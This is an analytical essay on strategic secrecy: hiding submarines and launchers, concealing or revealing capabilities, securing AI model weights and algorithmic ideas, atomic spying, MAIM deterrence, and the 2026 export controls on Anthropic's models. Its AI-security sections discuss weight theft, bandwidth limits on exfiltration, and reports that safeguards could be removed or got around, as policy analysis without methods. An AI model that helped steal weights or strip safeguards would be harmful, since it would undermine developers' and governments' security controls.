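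A country's ability to hide its launchers depends more on its size than on the year. A large country with many roads, forests and tunnels can probably keep some launchers hidden from current sensors, while a small one under constant watch may have to rely on having many launchers. In their brief, Lieber and Press similarly expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive an attack, and weaker states to struggle to do so.

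### A stolen schedule

All these calculations assume that the searcher starts with little information. An intruder can supply more, and Press lists cyber spying among the new ways to find nuclear forces.

If the enemy steals a patrol schedule that places the submarine in a square 100 kilometres on each side, the hunter that needed 17 years to reach a 95% chance of finding it would need about six days. The schedule shrinks the search area by a factor of a thousand, even though the submarine is just as quiet and the sonar is no better. A departure date alone may be enough, because an attack submarine waiting outside the port can follow the missile submarine from the start. Admiral David Jeremiah, who once commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans could count the Soviet missile submarines and know exactly where they were. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely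 to regain the advantage in quietness that made this possible.

A stolen list of decoys would help an enemy attack the missile brigade, just as a list of fake files would help a thief in an archive. If the enemy could still see all 200 objects and match them to the list, it could pick out and attack the 20 that aren't on it. The brigade would then have been better off without decoys if the money spent on them could have bought more launchers.

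The brigade can reduce this risk by not listing which vehicles are real, because each crew needs to know only about its own. Similarly, a submarine captain can choose a route at random once at sea and leave no detailed schedule on shore. But the navy still has to know roughly where each submarine is, if only to prevent collisions, and somebody has to deliver food and spare parts to the right vehicles. Keeping forces hidden therefore depends partly on the security of ordinary office computers.

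### Evidence that stays secret

A navy could settle much of the argument about whether submarines can stay hidden by spending several months searching for its own missile submarines at sea with its best sensors and AI. It would record how many it found, how many false contacts it chased each day, and how long it tracked each submarine before losing it. It would then repeat the exercise after giving the searchers the submarines' schedule, as if it had been stolen. An army could run a similar test with 20 real launchers and 180 decoys, using decoys built by a team that doesn't know how the searchers' AI works. Both tests would have to include jamming and be repeated with each new generation of AI.

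States may already run tests like these, but they have reason not to publish the results. If an enemy learned that a navy could track its submarines, it could change their routes or machinery to prevent this, and a navy that revealed its own submarines were easy to find would encourage enemies to look for them. Ludvik observes that this secrecy forced Lieber and Press to use Cold War data on Soviet submarines, which show how vulnerable submarines were then but not how vulnerable they are now. Jeremiah's account appeared in a journal in 2005, long after the Soviet Union collapsed.

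Outsiders therefore have to judge by what navies do. Russia and China guard their missile submarines close to home, which suggests that they expect the United States to find some of them in the open ocean. The United States sends its missile submarines on patrol alone and has made replacing them its top shipbuilding priority. This suggests that it expects them to stay hidden, although a navy is not a neutral judge of submarines it wants to build. A change in behaviour would be more informative, because if the United States began escorting its missile submarines or keeping them in defended waters, it would probably have learned that someone could find them.

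## What weaker secrecy would mean for rivalry between states

A navy that learns to track an enemy's missile submarines has to decide whether to let the enemy know. Keeping the ability secret may let the navy sink the submarines on the first day of a war. Revealing it may deter the enemy from starting a war, but the enemy will also try to make its submarines harder to find. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

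### Hidden to win, shown to deter

In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and chose to keep that ability secret. Green and Long (2017) recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a spy ring told the Soviets anyway. The Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

In 1983 the Reagan administration made the opposite choice. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the administration released radio messages that American listeners had intercepted from Soviet air defences, which exposed the Soviet account as a lie. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing their radio procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

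A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology was real but fed them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach and warns that a very secret weapon may disappoint in battle because nobody has practised with it. According to Green and Long, even in classified war games, where one organiser called secret weapons "magic pixie dust", many players have to take the weapons on trust because they can't learn what they do.

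### When the secret will probably leak

A simple model shows how the risk of a leak changes the choice. Let W be what a capability is worth in war if the enemy doesn't know about it, and k the share of that value left once the enemy has prepared. Let D be the deterrent value of revealing it, and s the chance that it stays secret until a war. Hiding the capability is worth sW + (1 − s)kW and revealing it is worth D + kW, so a state should hide it only if

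s > D / ((1 − k)W).

The table uses W = 100 and D = 30 and assumes a war would come in ten years. A secret with a half-life of 25 years has a 76% chance of lasting that long, and one with a half-life of five years has a 25% chance.

| Capability | Share of value left after exposure (k) | Hidden, 25-year half-life | Hidden, 5-year half-life | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for enemy radar | 0% | 76 | 25 | 30 |
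| Submarine tracking | 20% | 81 | 40 | 50 |
| New tank | 90% | 98 | 93 | 120 |

The state should hide the exploit and the submarine tracking if secrets last, and reveal them if secrets leak quickly. It should reveal the tank in either case. When the half-life falls to five years, the exploit loses about two-thirds of the value it has when hidden, while the tank loses about a twentieth.

Even 30 is a generous figure for the exploit's deterrent value, because an enemy who hears about it can search for the flaw and patch it, after which the exploit no longer works. The enemy might also remove the flaw during a routine AI search, without learning that anyone had a weapon based on it. A government that expects to lose its exploit has a reason to use it soon, which makes such weapons dangerous in a crisis.

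### Weights, ideas and the fact of success

AI models could be as important to a state as any of these weapons, and a state that leads in AI may want to hide both its methods and how far ahead it is.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stealing them could erase years of advantage and worsen the race between states. Weights are relatively easy to guard because the files are large. If special hardware let only a million bits per second leave the machines, a thief would need about six months to send out a two-terabyte file. At 32 bits per token, the same limit would let the model write about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 customers reading 50 tokens a second each. That would be acceptable for a military laboratory but not for a company with millions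 of customers.

Algorithmic ideas are the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and that some are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind in ideas needs eight times as much computing to match the leader, so stealing those ideas would be like getting eight times as many chips.

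A rival that steals a model's weights can use that one model immediately. Stolen ideas can improve every model it trains afterwards, but only if it has enough chips, data and engineers to use them.

The fact that research has succeeded is the hardest thing to hide, at least for a company that sells its models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. R1 may not have depended on o1, but once o1 was public every competitor knew that the approach was worth funding. Rivals can also train models on a public model's answers (distillation). A laboratory can hide a success by not releasing the model. Outsiders learned what Anthropic's unreleased model could do with lattices only because the company published the results.

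### Locking down the laboratories

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

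Level 5 requires a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in mid-2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible". The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

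In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI laboratories were leaving their most important ideas almost unprotected, and that this was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. To protect those ideas, he called for isolated data centres and strict vetting of staff, and he thought companies would need the government's help.

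Laboratories have since adopted some of this. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. Two months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could know about new models and moved some of its technology onto offline computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how a laboratory could meet level 5 by keeping the weights in small enclaves inside an air-gapped network and physically limiting how much data can leave.

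American policy has been less steady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

These measures protect weights better than ideas. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that every class of attacker could feasibly get ideas from people, for example through a careless conversation at a conference. The strictest protection would restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. It might also slow their work, so a state that guards its ideas too tightly could lose part of its lead.

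### What atomic spying saved

The best-documented theft of strategic technology is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. They tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme.

A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years. If he is right, the programme would have taken five or six years without spying, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

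Participants and historians disagree about how much the spies mattered. In the early 1990s, veterans of Soviet intelligence claimed much of the credit for the first Soviet bomb. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, confirmed that it copied the American design but stressed that his own scientists had developed a lighter and more powerful one, which they tested in 1951. This suggests that the stolen design saved about two years at most, unless the scientists also needed stolen information for their own bomb. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has argued that the main bottleneck was uranium, which spies could not supply.

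Theft shortens a project only if it speeds up the slowest part. Suppose a bomb needs a design, which takes five years unaided or three with stolen papers, and enough plutonium, which takes four years to produce. If work on both starts at the same time, theft shortens the project from five years to four. If the plutonium took six years, stealing the papers would save no time.

Chips are a similar bottleneck for a state that steals ideas about AI. A state that steals weights can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model. But the theft might get it a comparable model only a few months sooner, because open-weight models follow the leading ones closely at hacking. Those months could still matter a great deal if the model can find flaws that nobody has patched.

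### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that falls behind could also try to stop its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect this and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state. Rival states would therefore watch for attempts to build it and sabotage them, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build it.

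MAIM works only if secrecy is weak. A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about or sabotage a training run (the long computation that produces a model) that it can't reach. This helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend trying to keep a superpower out of AI companies. A laboratory that reached RAND's level 5 would be safer from theft, but its rivals could no longer tell what it was doing.

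AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects for deterrence, even now. They can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it. Rivals would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. A spy checking on a project could also steal its ideas, so the watched state may treat monitoring as an attack.

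Both kinds of mistake are serious. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. A state's spies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were close, and 10% of the time if it weren't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival really is close is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

Seven in ten attacks would therefore hit a project that posed no such threat, and the spies would still miss one in five dangerous projects. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the spies would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

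A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project also has to be quick. If the rival needs six months to get from a visible warning sign to superintelligence, and the watching state takes four months to notice the sign, one to decide and two to prepare, the sabotage comes a month too late.

Other critics focus on the threat itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs clear red lines that each side can monitor, and leaves open whether AI projects offer any. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed lines unclear and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. It also expects any such arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier. However, it notes that an uncontrolled race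 could escalate too.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. That may well be true, and MIRI agrees that states can't be expected to do nothing. This is a reason to expect sabotage, but it doesn't show that states would aim it at the right projects or stop after one attack.

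### No fallout to collect

The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The United States had a good way to detect a test, though, because an atomic explosion releases radioactive particles that the wind carries across borders. American weather aircraft collected some of these particles on paper filters within days of the first Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949.

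Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nothing like those filters is likely to exist for superintelligence. A data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but it may do so whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. There may also be no single moment to detect, since even the builders might need time to agree on what they had made. Some senior American officials doubted the evidence of the Soviet test despite the radioactive samples, and evidence about an AI system would be much easier to dispute.

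AI could partly make up for this by helping spies break into laboratories and read what they find. But the state being spied on could plant false test results, just as it can plant false war plans. According to AI Frontiers, a state that fears sabotage is likely to make its progress look slower than it is.

### When openness calms and when it tempts

Better information can calm a rivalry. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, largely thanks to satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the fear of a "missile gap" faded.

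But the same knowledge made an attack look easier. That month, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen sketched a plan for a surprise strike on the small Soviet force. President Kennedy never ordered it. In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly how far ahead the United States was. Many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

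A state has more reason to strike first if its enemy can find its hidden weapons. Suppose the state would suffer a loss of F if it struck first, a larger loss of S if the enemy did, and no loss if neither attacked. It does better to strike first if the chance that the enemy is about to attack is greater than F/S. If F is 60 and S is 70, that threshold is about 86%. Once the enemy has found the weapons, being struck first becomes much worse for the state. If S rises to 100, the threshold falls to 60%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to strike before it comes.

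When the missile brigade's crews choose their hiding places by rolling dice, most of the trucks would survive a strike, so the commander can wait. If the enemy can see every truck, it could destroy them all. The commander would then want to scatter the trucks earlier and launch sooner, and an enemy watching them leave might mistake this for preparations to attack.

AI could let one state learn more about its rival's laboratories than the rival learns in return. AI Frontiers argues that China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American security is lax and Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own citizens. If that is right, China would know roughly how far ahead or behind it was, while the United States would have to guess and might assume the worst.

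Inspections can make openness mutual. Hendrycks and colleagues compare what they want for AI with the Open Skies treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for military preparations. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. But inspectors also learn what their own country could target in an attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject agreements because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much about their defences.

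Weaker secrecy could loosen that constraint. If a rival has already copied a laboratory's files, inspectors can't reveal much more to it, and refusing them protects very little. A state whose secrets are still safe would risk as much from inspection as before, so the side that has lost more of its secrets may be the first to propose it.

AI might also allow inspections that reveal less. An AI system could examine a data centre and report only whether the owner had exceeded an agreed limit. That answer would reveal at most one bit about the project, however cleverly the other side analysed it. Each side would still have to trust that the system sent nothing else and that the owner hadn't hidden a second data centre. Nobody has built such a system, and AI Frontiers warns that it might arrive only after AI has passed the thresholds it was meant to check.

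### Guarding the means of breaking secrets

In June 2026 the United States briefly tried to keep foreigners from using a tool for finding software flaws. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos with limits on its hacking abilities. The order came the day after Senator Warner described the test of Mythos on classified systems, but no public evidence connects the two.

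The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In response, the company switched off both models for everyone. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could get around the models' safeguards.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to reportedly about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on standards for later models. The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations.

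The order would not have stopped a state with its own advanced models, and it applied equally to allies and rivals. An allied ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days. The interruption was too short to do much measurable harm, but it showed allies that Washington could cut them off without warning.

Allies also hold American secrets. Suppose the United States shares a plan with five allies, and each of the six countries has an independent 5% chance per year of an intrusion that exposes it. The yearly risk to the plan is about 26%. If the United States uses AI to reduce its own risk to 2% but keeps the tool from its allies, the risk to the plan falls only to about 24%. If all six countries reduce their risk to 2%, it falls to about 11%. Withholding the tool makes sense only if sharing it would help enemies more than it would help protect shared secrets, for example because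 an ally would let it leak.

A longer cut-off might push allies to build their own models. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain decided the next year to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958.
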